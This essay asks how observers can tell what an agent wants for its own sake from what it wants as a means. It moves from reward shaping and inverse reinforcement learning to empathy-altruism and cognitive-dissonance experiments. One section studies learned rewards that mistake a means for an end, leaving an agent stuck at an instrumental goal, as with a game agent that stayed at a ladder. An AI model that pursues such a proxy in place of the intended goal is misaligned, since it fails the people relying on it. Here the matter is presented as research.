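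This is because the potentials cancel along the way. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that, for a path of N steps, the new total reward is the old total plus γᴺΦ(final state) minus Φ(starting state). The agent can't change where it started, so the starting term doesn't affect its choices, but it can often choose where it ends up. In Grześ's example, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With the potentials added, the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is more than 10/99 (about a tenth). To rule this out, the potential has to be zero wherever a path stops.

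The theorem also applies to people who plan as well as these agents do. One rebel might care only about victory, while another also values each advance towards it for its own sake, minds each setback just as much, and counts none of this once the struggle is over. They will fight in exactly the same way, so their conduct won't reveal which of them treats progress only as a means. If the second rebel still counted her progress when the struggle ended, she might prefer to die at a high point, and her behaviour could then differ from the first rebel's. An agent's choices can therefore show how it ranks the possible endings, but not how it divides an ending's value among the steps leading to it.

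They also don't explain why one ending ranks above another. Most of what the courier hopes for will happen after she is dead. If a model of her life stops at her death, it has to include the value of everything she expects to follow in the number for that last state, so a single number combines her terminal goals with the means to them.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result to all changes to a reward function that leave the best policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee is for potentials that stay fixed, then compares twelve families of methods, many of which revise rewards during training. Grześ cites earlier work that extends the guarantee to some potentials that change, so the two rebels might still fight alike if one came to value different milestones.

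### If the agent may be irrational

All this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour, well or badly. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour we observe.

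The courier might want independence and plan sensibly. She might want her country to lose and reliably choose the worst way of bringing that about. Or she might want nothing and act by reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest description doesn't rule out the absurd ones, because they are about as simple as any that fit. Describing the courier as acting by reflex, for example, only requires describing her behaviour, with no wants added. Observing her in more situations wouldn't help either, because the argument applies even if we know what she would do in every situation she could face. They conclude that an observer has to assume something about how people's wants lead to their actions, and that behaviour alone can never confirm the assumption.

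We don't need to take the perverse courier seriously, because we know roughly how people plan from our own experience and from talking to others. But ordinary failures of planning are a real possibility when someone dies for a cause. A volunteer who steps forward in front of cheering comrades may value independence above his life, or he may value his life more and be too embarrassed to think. Revealed preference theory would assign him the same ranking in either case.

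### Taking means for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much can go wrong when an observer mistakes a means for an end. In its opening example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

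To study the mistake they use an imaginary world with only three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and goes to the instrumental goal.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes, or move on to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal has a large reward M. The agent always drops back from it to the common state.

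With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and about 1% in each of the others. Its average reward is about 0.19 per step, the highest it can get. Staying at the instrumental goal forever gives the lowest average, −1. Yet the instrumental goal has a high value because it is one step away from a reward of 20. An agent there can expect about 18.6 more total reward than one in the common state.

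An observer might mistake a little of this value for reward and record the instrumental goal's reward as +1 when it is really −1. An agent that follows the recorded rewards can then collect 1 at every step by staying at the instrumental goal. If it moves on, it collects 20 once and then waits about a hundred steps for another chance, which averages only about 0.21 per step. So it stays there forever, which is the worst it can do by the true rewards.

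Marklund and colleagues call a mistaken reward function a conflation if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value. At β = 0 there is no mistake, and at β = 1 the observer has entirely mistaken the value for the reward. They prove in Theorem 1 that if β stays above some fixed positive level, however small, the agent will do as badly as possible when M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the threshold for β given by the condition in their proof is slightly over 0.06.

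Theorem 2 shows how an observer could make the mistake. In a common way of training AI systems, people say which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer, and the system infers rewards that explain their answers. This method assumes that people add up only the rewards within each stretch. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also count the value of the state where the stretch ends, because they can see what it is likely to lead to. If two one-step stretches start from the same state, they differ only in where they end, so the answers depend only on the values of the end states, and the system records those values as rewards. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned rewards equal the values apart from a constant, which is the complete mistake (β = 1).

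By Theorem 3, if a system learns its rewards this way in the three-state world and people judge the values correctly, it will stay at the instrumental goal forever whenever M is more than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.01 that threshold is just above 1, so the terminal goal needn't be worth much for the mistake to be as bad as possible.

Theorem 2 depends on a particular model of how people choose and on one-step comparisons. When the comparisons cover longer stretches, the system learns a mixture of reward and value. Theorems 1 and 3 apply only to this one small world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to later work. They expect the problem to arise where the end is hard to reach often and the means is easy to repeat. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent trained on learned rewards stayed at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use to reach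 a key.

A biographer can make the same mistake about a rebel who spends years smuggling weapons to free her country. She values smuggling highly because of what it leads to, but a biographer who saw only her choices might write that she loved the struggle for its own sake. That description would fit everything she did during the war. It would fail once she could choose between winning the war and prolonging it, because a rebel who loved the struggle for its own sake might prolong it.

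### What a second environment adds

The results so far concern an agent in a single environment, and some of the ambiguity goes away when an observer can watch the same agent in several. Amin and Singh first set aside differences that no experiment could detect. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the agent's behavior in any environment, so they treat the resulting rewards as equivalent to the originals. They also set aside the agent that cares about nothing. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability and show that the right experiments can remove it.

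They illustrate this with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may want to reach only x, or it may also like another square, y, and pass through y when that adds no steps. Both explanations fit its behavior. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new path shows that it also likes y. In another maze, it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which also shows roughly how much it likes each.

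If the experimenter can arrange the environment in any way, very few experiments are enough to measure how much the agent values each state relative to the best and worst ones. The agent first chooses between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until the best and worst states are identified. Then, for every other state, it chooses between staying there for sure and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds, halving the range each time, until the agent values the gamble as much as the state. For a hundred states and an accuracy of about 1%, this takes about twenty experiments.

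In practice, experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which they could change a ten-by-ten maze only by building walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When they used a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why a second environment helps. Their agent chooses partly at random, taking better actions more often, so an observer can learn from how often it takes each one. But they prove in Theorem 1 that in a single environment, whatever value an observer assigns to each state, some reward function fits both those values and the agent's behaviour. With three states and two actions there are six rewards to find, but the behaviour supplies only three independent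 numbers, one for each state, so three of the rewards could be anything.

By Theorem 2, if we see the same agent in two environments that differ enough, at most one reward function fits both, apart from a constant. The environments must differ in where actions lead or in how much the agent discounts the future. The courier shows why this works, in a numerical version of the altered-situation test. Suppose independence is worth I to her for its own sake, the end of conscription is worth K, and independence will end conscription with probability p. Independence is then worth I + pK to her in total. If p is 1 and her choices imply a total of 12, I could be anything from 0 to 12. If we could also observe her where p is 0, and her choices there implied a total of 3, then I would have to be 3 and K would have to be 9.

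Some goals would remain hidden even so. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an observer can't fully identify the rewards, however many agents they observe, if the situation includes things that no action can influence. If the courier cares for its own sake about the outcome of a war on another continent but can't affect it, her choices may never show that she cares. The paper also points out that an observer who can't identify the rewards may still learn enough to predict good behaviour in a new environment, much as the police officer could predict what the organiser would do without knowing her ends.

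### An act that nobody can repeat

The courier's death provides almost none of the data that these positive results need. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows how often the agent takes each action in each state, which they estimate by counting actions in a record where every state occurs repeatedly. We can't tell from a single departure whether she would have gone 95 times out of 100 or 55. In their model, her preference for going would be nearly fifteen times as strong in the first case as in the second.

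They also examine decisions over a limited period, which are closer to a human life. Observers then need many separate histories, because each one is short. If the agent passes through a state once and never returns, adding the same constant to the reward for every action available there won't change its behaviour. The courier's choice can show that she preferred going to staying, but not whether the moment of decision was wonderful or terrible for her.

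Even with many histories, their main positive theorem for limited periods takes the reward in the final state as given. In the courier's case, that reward is a large part of what we want to find out. Her final state is her death, together with whatever she expected it to do for her country, her family or her reputation. We cannot assume a value for that state and then use it to discover what she died for.

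Some couriers have gone when their families were safe, and others when the war was already won. We could combine their choices to supply the missing environments only if they all wanted the same things, because Theorem 2 requires the same rewards in both environments. The courier's own earlier choices are a better source, because she made them in different circumstances and some required considerable sacrifice. We can infer from them what she wanted on the day she died only if her ends had not changed by then.

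## Experiments that separate ends from means in people

Psychologists can give many people a mild version of the courier's choice and change the circumstances for some of them, though nobody can rerun her own choice with one circumstance changed. They have run such experiments since about 1980, mostly to test psychological egoism, the thesis that Yudkowsky's philosopher defended in the case of the mother and the truck. These researchers usually call terminal goals "ultimate" goals or desires.

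### The soldier and the grenade

The standard hard case for egoism is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. No desire about himself seems to explain what he does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on egoism. *Altruism*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, collects some egoist answers. The soldier may have wanted to escape the guilt and shame of letting the others die, to win their admiration, or to earn a reward in an afterlife. He may also have misjudged the danger.

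Egoists who explain the sacrifice by guilt usually say that the soldier could not have lived with himself. If he cared only about his own feelings, this literally means he expected the rest of his life, with the guilt, to be worse than no life at all. A twenty-year-old soldier who expects two terrible years and fifty tolerable ones has a selfish reason to stay away from the grenade. People also seldom feel guilty about failing to do something unless they already cared about it or thought they ought to do it, so the egoist has to explain that earlier concern as well.

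Neither point refutes the guilt answer in a particular case, since a man might have learned as a child to care only about avoiding guilt. But egoism is a claim about everyone. A single soldier who wanted his comrades to live, and not because their survival would benefit him, would refute it, but such a soldier is hard to identify.

### Pleasure as a result and pleasure as an end

The English clergyman Joseph Butler argued in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726) that the pleasure of getting what we want depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. He pointed out that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because they have an appetite for food. Butler was attacking an inference behind much of egoism's appeal: people usually feel pleased when they get what they want, so the pleasure was what they wanted.

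Butler granted that every desire belongs to the person who has it, as does the pleasure of satisfying it. But if that makes every action self-love, he said, we will need new words to distinguish a cool calculation of advantage from an act of revenge or friendship by which someone "runs upon certain ruin". Someone who dies to destroy an enemy may disregard their own interest as completely as the soldier does, so a death can be evidence against egoism without being evidence of love for anybody.

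Joel Feinberg's *Psychological Egoism* (1978) develops Butler's argument with a story about Abraham Lincoln, which Feinberg warns may be apocryphal. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all men do good out of selfishness when they passed a sow whose piglets were drowning in a slough. He stopped the coach, ran back and lifted them out. When his companion asked where the selfishness came in, Lincoln said that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg replies that the rescue could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about the pigs. Borrowing an example from William James, he compares inferring that Lincoln acted for the satisfaction, because he felt it, to inferring that an ocean liner crosses the Atlantic in order to burn coal, because it burns coal on the way.

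This is right about the coal, but it doesn't show quite as much as Feinberg thinks. Suppose a man collects stamps only because he wants other collectors to admire him. He is delighted to find a rare stamp, and wouldn't be if he had no desire for stamps, but he wants them as a means. Similarly, Lincoln's relief shows that he wanted the pigs out of the mud, but not why. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson make this objection to Butler in *Unto Others* (1998). They describe egoism as a claim about "our ultimate desires" (quoted by the philosopher John Brunero), so an egoist can accept that people desire food, healthy pigs and their comrades' safety, and deny only that any of these desires is ultimate.

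Sober and Wilson also used evolution to argue against egoism. Natural selection favours parents who look after their children. Such parents might have an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, or they might desire only to avoid distress. In the second case, they must also feel distress whenever a child is in need and believe that helping is the best way to end it. If either the distress or the belief is missing, the child goes without help. Sober and Wilson thought the direct desire more reliable, and so more likely to have evolved. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in 2007 that evolution could have made the distress and the belief just as reliable. Even if Sober and Wilson are right about parents, extending their conclusion to soldiers and strangers would require a further argument.

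Feinberg thought the question belonged to experimental psychology. He wrote that egoism is a claim about human motives, but that its defenders seldom offered evidence from controlled experiments, and that psychologists mostly avoided the claim because it was so broad and vague.

### Giving away the benefits of helping

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson, at the University of Kansas, set out to test whether people can care about another person's welfare "as an ultimate goal", as he puts it in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009). *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) presents his empathy-altruism hypothesis, which claims that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person. By empathy Batson means feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone in need, as distinct from personal distress, such as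 feeling alarmed or upset oneself. Joshua May notes in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (2011) that psychological egoism must be false if this hypothesis is true.

People who feel empathy help more, but they might do so for their own benefit. Empathy might be unpleasant, and they might help to stop feeling it. They might also have learned that others blame them most for walking away from someone they feel sorry for. So Batson listed the benefits that helping brings to the helper, and for each one he designed an experiment in which some participants could get the benefit without helping. If they wanted only that benefit, they should have helped less than the other participants. If they wanted the other person to be better off, they should have helped just as much, since only helping would achieve that.

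This is the altered-situation test, with the same logic as the table of couriers, but the researchers changed the situation for real people and counted what those people did. They assigned people to each version at random, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the change and not to the kind of person in each group.

### Trading places with Elaine

The best known of these experiments is the first one in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), by Batson and four colleagues. Forty-four female psychology students took part one at a time. Each watched a scripted recording that she believed was live closed-circuit video of another student, Elaine, doing a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. After the second trial Elaine, who was clearly suffering, explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks.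 The assistant suggested that the observer might be willing to take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the observer whether she would.

The experimenters told half the women that if they declined, they would have to watch eight more trials, and told the others that they could leave. To vary empathy, they gave each woman a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Earlier research suggested that people feel more empathy for someone like themselves, so the experimenters made Elaine's answers very similar to the woman's own for half the women and very different for the rest. They had collected the women's answers several weeks earlier. This gave four groups of eleven. The table shows how many in each group agreed to take the shocks.

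| Elaine's values and interests | Free to leave | Must watch eight more trials |
|---|---|---|
| Very different (low empathy) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Very similar (high empathy) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The women in the top row behaved as egoism predicts. Most helped if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, and most left if they could. The women in the bottom row could have ended an unpleasant experience just as easily, but nearly all of them offered to take the shocks.

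Groups of eleven are small, but a gap as wide as the one between two and ten would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand experiments if similarity made no difference. The comparison between ten and nine is weaker evidence. Batson's argument depends on the exit making no difference to women with high empathy, and an experiment with groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

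The first experiment also assumes that similarity worked by raising empathy. The paper's second experiment varied feelings differently. All the participants took a placebo. The experimenters told some of them that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so that they would attribute any tender feelings to the drug and think their real reaction to Elaine was distress. They told the others that it would make them uneasy, so that they would discount their distress and notice their sympathy. Again, when leaving was easy, the women who thought of their reaction as sympathy were much more likely to help.

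The reasoning has a gap that adding participants would not fix. A woman who leaves the room may still think about Elaine, a possibility the psychologists Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein raised in 1991. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* asks whether you would expect to stop being troubled if you left your own mother in grave distress. If women with high empathy expected to keep thinking about Elaine, leaving would not have seemed like an escape from their own distress, and even an egoist among them would have had a reason to help. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy participants thought it would be to put the person out of their minds. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants thought it would be easy.

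### Sadness, guilt and blame

Participants may also have helped others in order to cheer themselves up. *Why help others*, a review of research on rodents, young children and adults, quotes Darwin's version of this idea, that we relieve another's suffering so that "our own painful feelings may be at the same time relieved". Letting participants leave would not remove this motive, because they could still be sad after leaving the room.

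In *Empathy-Based Helping* (1987), the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested whether people who feel empathy help others in order to improve their own mood. In one experiment, they gave participants a placebo and told them it would fix their mood for a while. Participants who felt empathy no longer helped more than the others when they believed helping could not improve their mood. Batson and colleagues responded in *Negative-State Relief and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (1989), where they told some participants that they were about to watch a film that would cheer them up. These participants could expect to feel better whether or not they helped, but those who felt empathy still helped.

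If people helped only to relieve sadness, both procedures should have reduced their helping, but only Cialdini's did. The story about a drug that keeps mood from changing may have distracted people from the person in need. Alternatively, people may not expect a film to relieve this particular sadness. The second explanation would make the results compatible with egoism, as the memory of Elaine would have.

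Guilt is closer to the reply about the grenade. In *Five Studies Testing Two New Egoistic Alternatives to the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (1988), Batson and colleagues gave some participants an excuse not to help by telling them that most people asked had refused. Participants with little empathy then helped much less often, but those with high empathy still tended to help. Another of the studies tested pride. Some participants expected a chance to spare a stranger from shocks, but learned before they could act that she would not get any. Those who felt empathy were about as pleased as if they had spared her themselves. Such news should disappoint someone who wants to be a rescuer, just as a reprieve would disappoint someone who wants martyrdom.

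Avoiding blame from other people is the easiest of these benefits to remove, because an experimenter can make the choice secret. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* describes the rival explanation as one about reputation, in which people help because they have learned that others will blame them if they don't when the situation calls for empathy. Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this explanation in 1986. Participants read two notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student far from home who hoped to find a friend. The experimenters asked some participants to imagine how she felt and others to study objectively how she got her message across. They then invited everyone to join a study of long-term relationships, which would mean spending time with Janet.

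In the secret version, each participant believed that nobody else would read the notes. Participants returned their answers in sealed envelopes to a professor who did not know that Janet was lonely, and Janet would learn of the invitation only if the participant accepted it. In the public version, the experimenter would see everything and Janet would hear of a refusal. Participants who had imagined her feelings offered her more time in both versions, so fear of blame does not explain why empathy makes people help.

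Self-interest might still explain part of the participants' helping if they believed that someone else was watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an omniscient God would know what was in a sealed envelope. Participants who thought that God punishes people for ignoring those in need, especially when they feel for them, would have helped in the secret version out of self-interest. Batson's experiments did not test this possibility, a serious omission when the question is about martyrs. Belief in divine punishment is also the egoist's remaining explanation for a soldier who could expect neither thanks nor a long life without guilt.

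### When the other person feels like oneself

Ten years after the drug experiment, Cialdini and other colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), which was that people help those they feel at one with. If someone no longer distinguishes between themselves and a friend, rescuing the friend is in a way looking after themselves, and asking whether the motive is selfish no longer makes sense. To measure this feeling, the researchers showed participants seven pairs of circles with increasing overlap and asked which pair best described their relationship with the person in need. They also asked how far participants would use the word "we" to describe themselves and that person. In three studies, these answers accounted for people's willingness to help, and empathy explained nothing further.

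Batson and colleagues replied in the same year that these studies had methodological flaws, and in two experiments designed to avoid them, empathy clearly did lead to helping. The word "one" is also a problem for the explanation. A woman of thirty who saves for her old age is prudent rather than generous, because she will be the pensioner who benefits. To show that a rescuer is selfish in that way, an experimenter would need evidence that the rescuer believes he literally is the person he rescues. Someone who picks two overlapping circles has said only that the two people are close or alike. May remarks in another paper that a man who believed he existed in two separate bodies would be delusional.

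Cialdini's measure may well predict who helps, but that does not make the helping egoistic. A person can feel at one with a comrade, say "we" about the two of them, and still want the comrade to survive for the comrade's own sake.

### Where the dispute stands

Batson reviewed the evidence in 2011 and tentatively concluded that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for it. He quoted Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth, but the rule works only if the list of possibilities is complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in 2025, the experiments make a strong case against many forms of egoism but do not establish altruism. Besides the selfish motive of avoiding divine punishment, the entry lists motives that are neither selfish nor altruistic. A participant might want to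 follow a moral principle or a norm of her culture. She might also help out of habit or an inherited reflex, with no ultimate desire behind it. The experiments with Elaine and Janet were not designed to exclude these explanations.

Most of the original experiments were small, and many findings in social psychology from that period have failed when others repeated them. The basic link between empathy and helping has held up better than most. McAuliffe and colleagues tested it online in 2018 with 680 people, after publishing their plan in advance, and called their findings "unambiguously supportive". Results with money are less consistent. In a dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another player, who has no say. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports that asking people to take the other player's perspective did not make them give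 more. *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* reports that players gave away more than 70% of their money after an exercise in empathy, and attributes this partly to the images they saw of the recipient suffering. Empathy may do little to increase giving to a stranger who merely has less money.

These later studies test only whether empathy makes people more generous, and an egoist can accept that it does. The inference from generosity to an ultimate desire still depends on the experiments with exits, excuses and sealed envelopes.

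Research on children offers some independent support. Toddlers of about eighteen months will cross a room to hand an experimenter a clothespin he has dropped, even when they have to leave a new toy and get no reward. They are probably too young to be managing their reputations, but their parents may well have rewarded them for helping before.

### From electric shocks to death

Helping in these experiments meant taking a series of shocks or spending some hours with a lonely student. In a study published in 1983, Batson and colleagues tested what happens when helping is more painful. They told participants that the shocks they would take were the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who reported a good deal of empathy then tended to leave when they could. Batson had expected this, reasoning that an ultimate desire to help need not be stronger than the desire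 to avoid pain. But the result would also fit the view that these people had wanted only to feel better and now found that leaving was the easier way to do it.

Someone who dies for others accepts a far greater harm than the one these participants refused. We cannot assume that this person was moved by a stronger form of the same motive. They may also have had a motive that played little part in how participants responded to Elaine, such as loyalty to a unit, hatred of an enemy or hope of heaven.

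In one respect a death is better evidence than any laboratory result, because it can remove more of the pleasures that egoists point to than an experimenter could. A participant who helps Elaine can feel proud all week, but a soldier who doesn't believe in an afterlife can't expect to enjoy that pride or most other rewards after he dies. Dying would still spare him the guilt of surviving, and it would satisfy a desire to be remembered if he cared about fame he wouldn't live to enjoy.

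The other differences all make a death harder to interpret. Batson's team chose at random which women could leave, but nobody randomly assigns soldiers time to run or rebels a belief in heaven, so people who die in one situation may differ in many ways from people who survive in another. A soldier also has only a second or two to react to a grenade, and after years of drills he may act from training before he has weighed anything. Batson's participants had time to think about their answers. They also believed the shocks would follow, so their answers weren't merely hypothetical.

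A woman's offer to take Elaine's place shows little about her own motive. Each woman faced only one version of the choice, and of the eleven who had little in common with Elaine and could have left, two made the same offer. By comparing the women with one another, the experimenters could conclude that empathy tends to make people help whether or not they can leave, but they could not conclude that any one volunteer wanted Elaine's welfare for its own sake. They could at least have asked her, or invited her back and given her a different version of the choice, which nobody can do with someone who has died.

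All the experiments were also about one person helping another. The soldier's comrades are people, but independence and land reform are not, and people don't feel the same tenderness towards a constitution that they might feel towards Elaine. Batson uses the term "principlism" for motives whose ultimate goal is to uphold a moral principle, such as justice. In 2011 he wrote that he knew of no clear evidence that any moral principle works as an ultimate goal in people, and none that rules it out. An organiser who dies for land reform because she thinks it is just would be acting on such a motive, if anyone does. Batson's method could also test for this motive. Experimenters would let people look just, feel just or avoid blame without justice being done, and see whether they still insisted on justice.

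## Whether a sacrifice can turn a cause into an end

Batson and his critics wanted to know which ends people already had, but people's ends can also change. If losing her job and going to prison led the organiser to want land reform for its own sake, she died for a terminal goal that her earlier sacrifices had helped to create. This is possible only if making large sacrifices for a means can help turn it into an end.

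### Money and virtue

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill argues that means often become ends, and his main example is money. At first, he says, money is no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, because it is worth only what it will buy. But people come to associate it with everything they have used it to get, and some end up wanting it for itself. Their desire to have money is often stronger than their desire to spend it, and it keeps growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade. Someone who wanted money only to buy those things would lose interest in it as those desires faded. The miser still wants it, so he passes a kind of altered-situation test.

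Mill thinks that power and fame become ends in the same way, and so does virtue. People first care about virtue because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and some later come to love it even where it brings no further benefit. This seemed to conflict with Mill's view that people desire only happiness as an end, so he argued that when someone loves money or virtue for itself, it has become part of that person's happiness. The philosopher G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that Mill's admissions about money and virtue are in "naked and glaring contradiction" with his claim that people desire only pleasure. Their disagreement matters less here, because both accept that people sometimes want money for its own sake after first wanting it as a means.

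Mill also warns that people can keep pursuing something without wanting it. He distinguishes desire from will, and says that will begins as "the child of desire" but can pass under the control of habit. A person with fixed purposes may carry them out even when doing so no longer brings any pleasure, or brings more pain than pleasure. So if the organiser went on working for land reform after she stopped believing it would feed anyone, she might have come to want it for itself, or she might have been continuing out of habit after ten years of daily work.

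Mill's account is hard to apply to sacrifice. On his view, money becomes an end because people associate it with the satisfactions it has brought them. The organiser's cause, land reform, has brought her unemployment and prison. If association alone explained what she values, we would expect her to have come to dislike land reform, unless the friendships she made while working for it outweighed those hardships.

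### Motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) proposed a more general theory that does not depend on pleasant associations. He was arguing against psychologists who traced every adult motive back to a few instincts. He held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves, so that the remaining link is "historical, not functional". One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker and no longer needs the sea, but he longs for it more than ever.

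The example closest to the organiser is a young mother who never wanted her child. At first she looks after it only because she fears the law and her neighbours' criticism, because she does any job well out of habit, or because she hopes the child will support her in old age. Over years of caring for the child, she comes to love it. The child grows up and becomes a criminal who drains her savings, her neighbours criticise her for indulging him, and the law no longer obliges her to do anything. All her original reasons have gone, and some now count against helping him, but she still helps him.

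If this happened as Allport describes, it is good evidence of a new end, since events have removed the original benefits one after another. She may still help her son for some other reason, such as not being able to bear thinking of herself as a mother who gave up. Allport also tells the story to illustrate a conclusion he had already reached.

His experimental evidence is firmer but concerns simpler behaviour. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often kept it up when they were full. Others kept taking a long route for a while after learning a shorter one. Rats whose ears had been treated with an irritant were still scratching unusually often a month after the experiment began, though a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept the faster pace after the bonus ended. These results show that behaviour can outlast its original purpose, but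 not whether it has become an end in itself or, as seems likely with the scratching, only a habit.

The psychologist William McDougall had already raised a related objection, asking why the most practised habits motivate people so little if habits turn into motives. People walk and get dressed all their lives without acquiring a passion for either. Allport answered that a skill motivates people only while they are still perfecting it. People learning to drive are eager to do it, for example, but once they are experienced they drive just to get somewhere. On this view, lasting interests are the ones that nobody can complete, such as art, science, religion and love. A political cause still far from victory would fit this description well. If the theory is right, the organiser might have lost some of her passion for land reform if the government had granted it, even if she had come to want it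 for its own sake.

If Allport is right, a letter the organiser wrote at twenty saying she had taken up land reform to feed children does not show biographers that she died for the children at forty. But he explains the change in motive by years of practice and involvement, which people can have without giving up much. We still need a reason to think that sacrifice itself helps turn a cause into an end.

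### An embarrassing test and a dull discussion

People who have suffered to join a group often speak highly of it, but perhaps only those who were already keen on it were willing to suffer. The same problem arises with anyone who has gone to prison for a cause. Aronson and Mills avoided it in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959) by deciding at random who would have to suffer.

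Sixty-three college women volunteered for group discussions about the psychology of sex. The experimenter told most of them that they first had to pass an "embarrassment test", which involved reading aloud while he watched for blushing and hesitation. Everyone who took the test passed. Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was a live meeting of her new group. It was actually a recording of three students discussing the sexual behaviour of animals, made as tedious as possible with mumbling, contradictions and unfinished sentences. Afterwards the women rated the discussion and the people in it on 17 scales, such as dull to interesting.

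| Group (21 women each) | What they read aloud | Average total rating |
|---|---|---|
| No initiation | Nothing | 166.7 |
| Mild initiation | Five words about sex, none of them obscene | 171.1 |
| Severe initiation | Twelve obscene words and two explicit passages from novels | 195.3 |

The women who had been through the severe initiation liked the group most, and a gap as large as the one between them and the mild group would arise by chance less than once in twenty experiments. (The averages printed for the two halves of the first group's ratings add up to 170.1, so at least one of that group's figures must be wrong, but either total is far below 195.3.)

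Aronson and Mills explained this by cognitive dissonance, a theory Leon Festinger had published two years earlier. It holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts clash, and change one to relieve the discomfort. A woman who has humiliated herself to join a boring group can tell herself that the reading wasn't so bad or that the group isn't so boring. After the severe test, it was hard to believe that the reading wasn't so bad. Psychologists call the result effort justification. The organiser could hardly tell herself that prison wasn't so bad, so on this theory she would have had a strong motive to think more highly of land reform.

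### A higher rating or a new end

None of this shows that the women had acquired a new terminal goal. They rated a discussion, but nobody asked what they wanted from the group or offered them a choice between it and something else they wanted. A woman who came to believe that the discussions were interesting might just have hoped to learn more from them.

We can see this gap in the courier's sum, I + pK. For the organiser, I is what land reform is worth for its own sake, K is what feeding the children is worth, and p is the chance that reform will feed them. If her total rises after two years in prison, any of the three could have risen. Only a rise in I from zero would turn reform from a mere means into an end. A rise in p would be a natural way to relieve dissonance, because she could tell herself that prison was worth it since reform really will feed the children. Reform would then still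 be a means, but she would be more confident that it works.

At least one group of psychologists has interpreted the 1959 result in roughly this way. *Counterfinality* proposes that people think a means is more effective when it harms their other goals. The women had to give up their dignity to join the group, so on this account they saw joining as a better means to whatever they had joined for.

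An experiment could distinguish the two readings. After the initiation, the experimenters would tell some of the women that the group would teach them nothing, bring them no friends and never find out if they left. If, even then, those who had suffered more were keener to stay than the others, that would be some evidence that they wanted membership for its own sake, although they might also stay to avoid feeling foolish.

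### Does the effect hold up?

Later researchers repeated the experiment with changes. *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) describes a version with extra conditions to rule out other explanations of the effect. In *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, Kamau (2013) put seventy people through a severe or a mild initiation and gave about half of them a reward for completing it. The effect of severity on people's opinion of the group depended on whether they received the reward.

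The largest recent test used a different dissonance procedure. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees. The experimenters reminded some students that they were free to refuse and told others to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about something else. According to the usual version of the theory, students who freely chose to argue against their own view should have changed their minds most, because they couldn't blame anyone else for what they had written.

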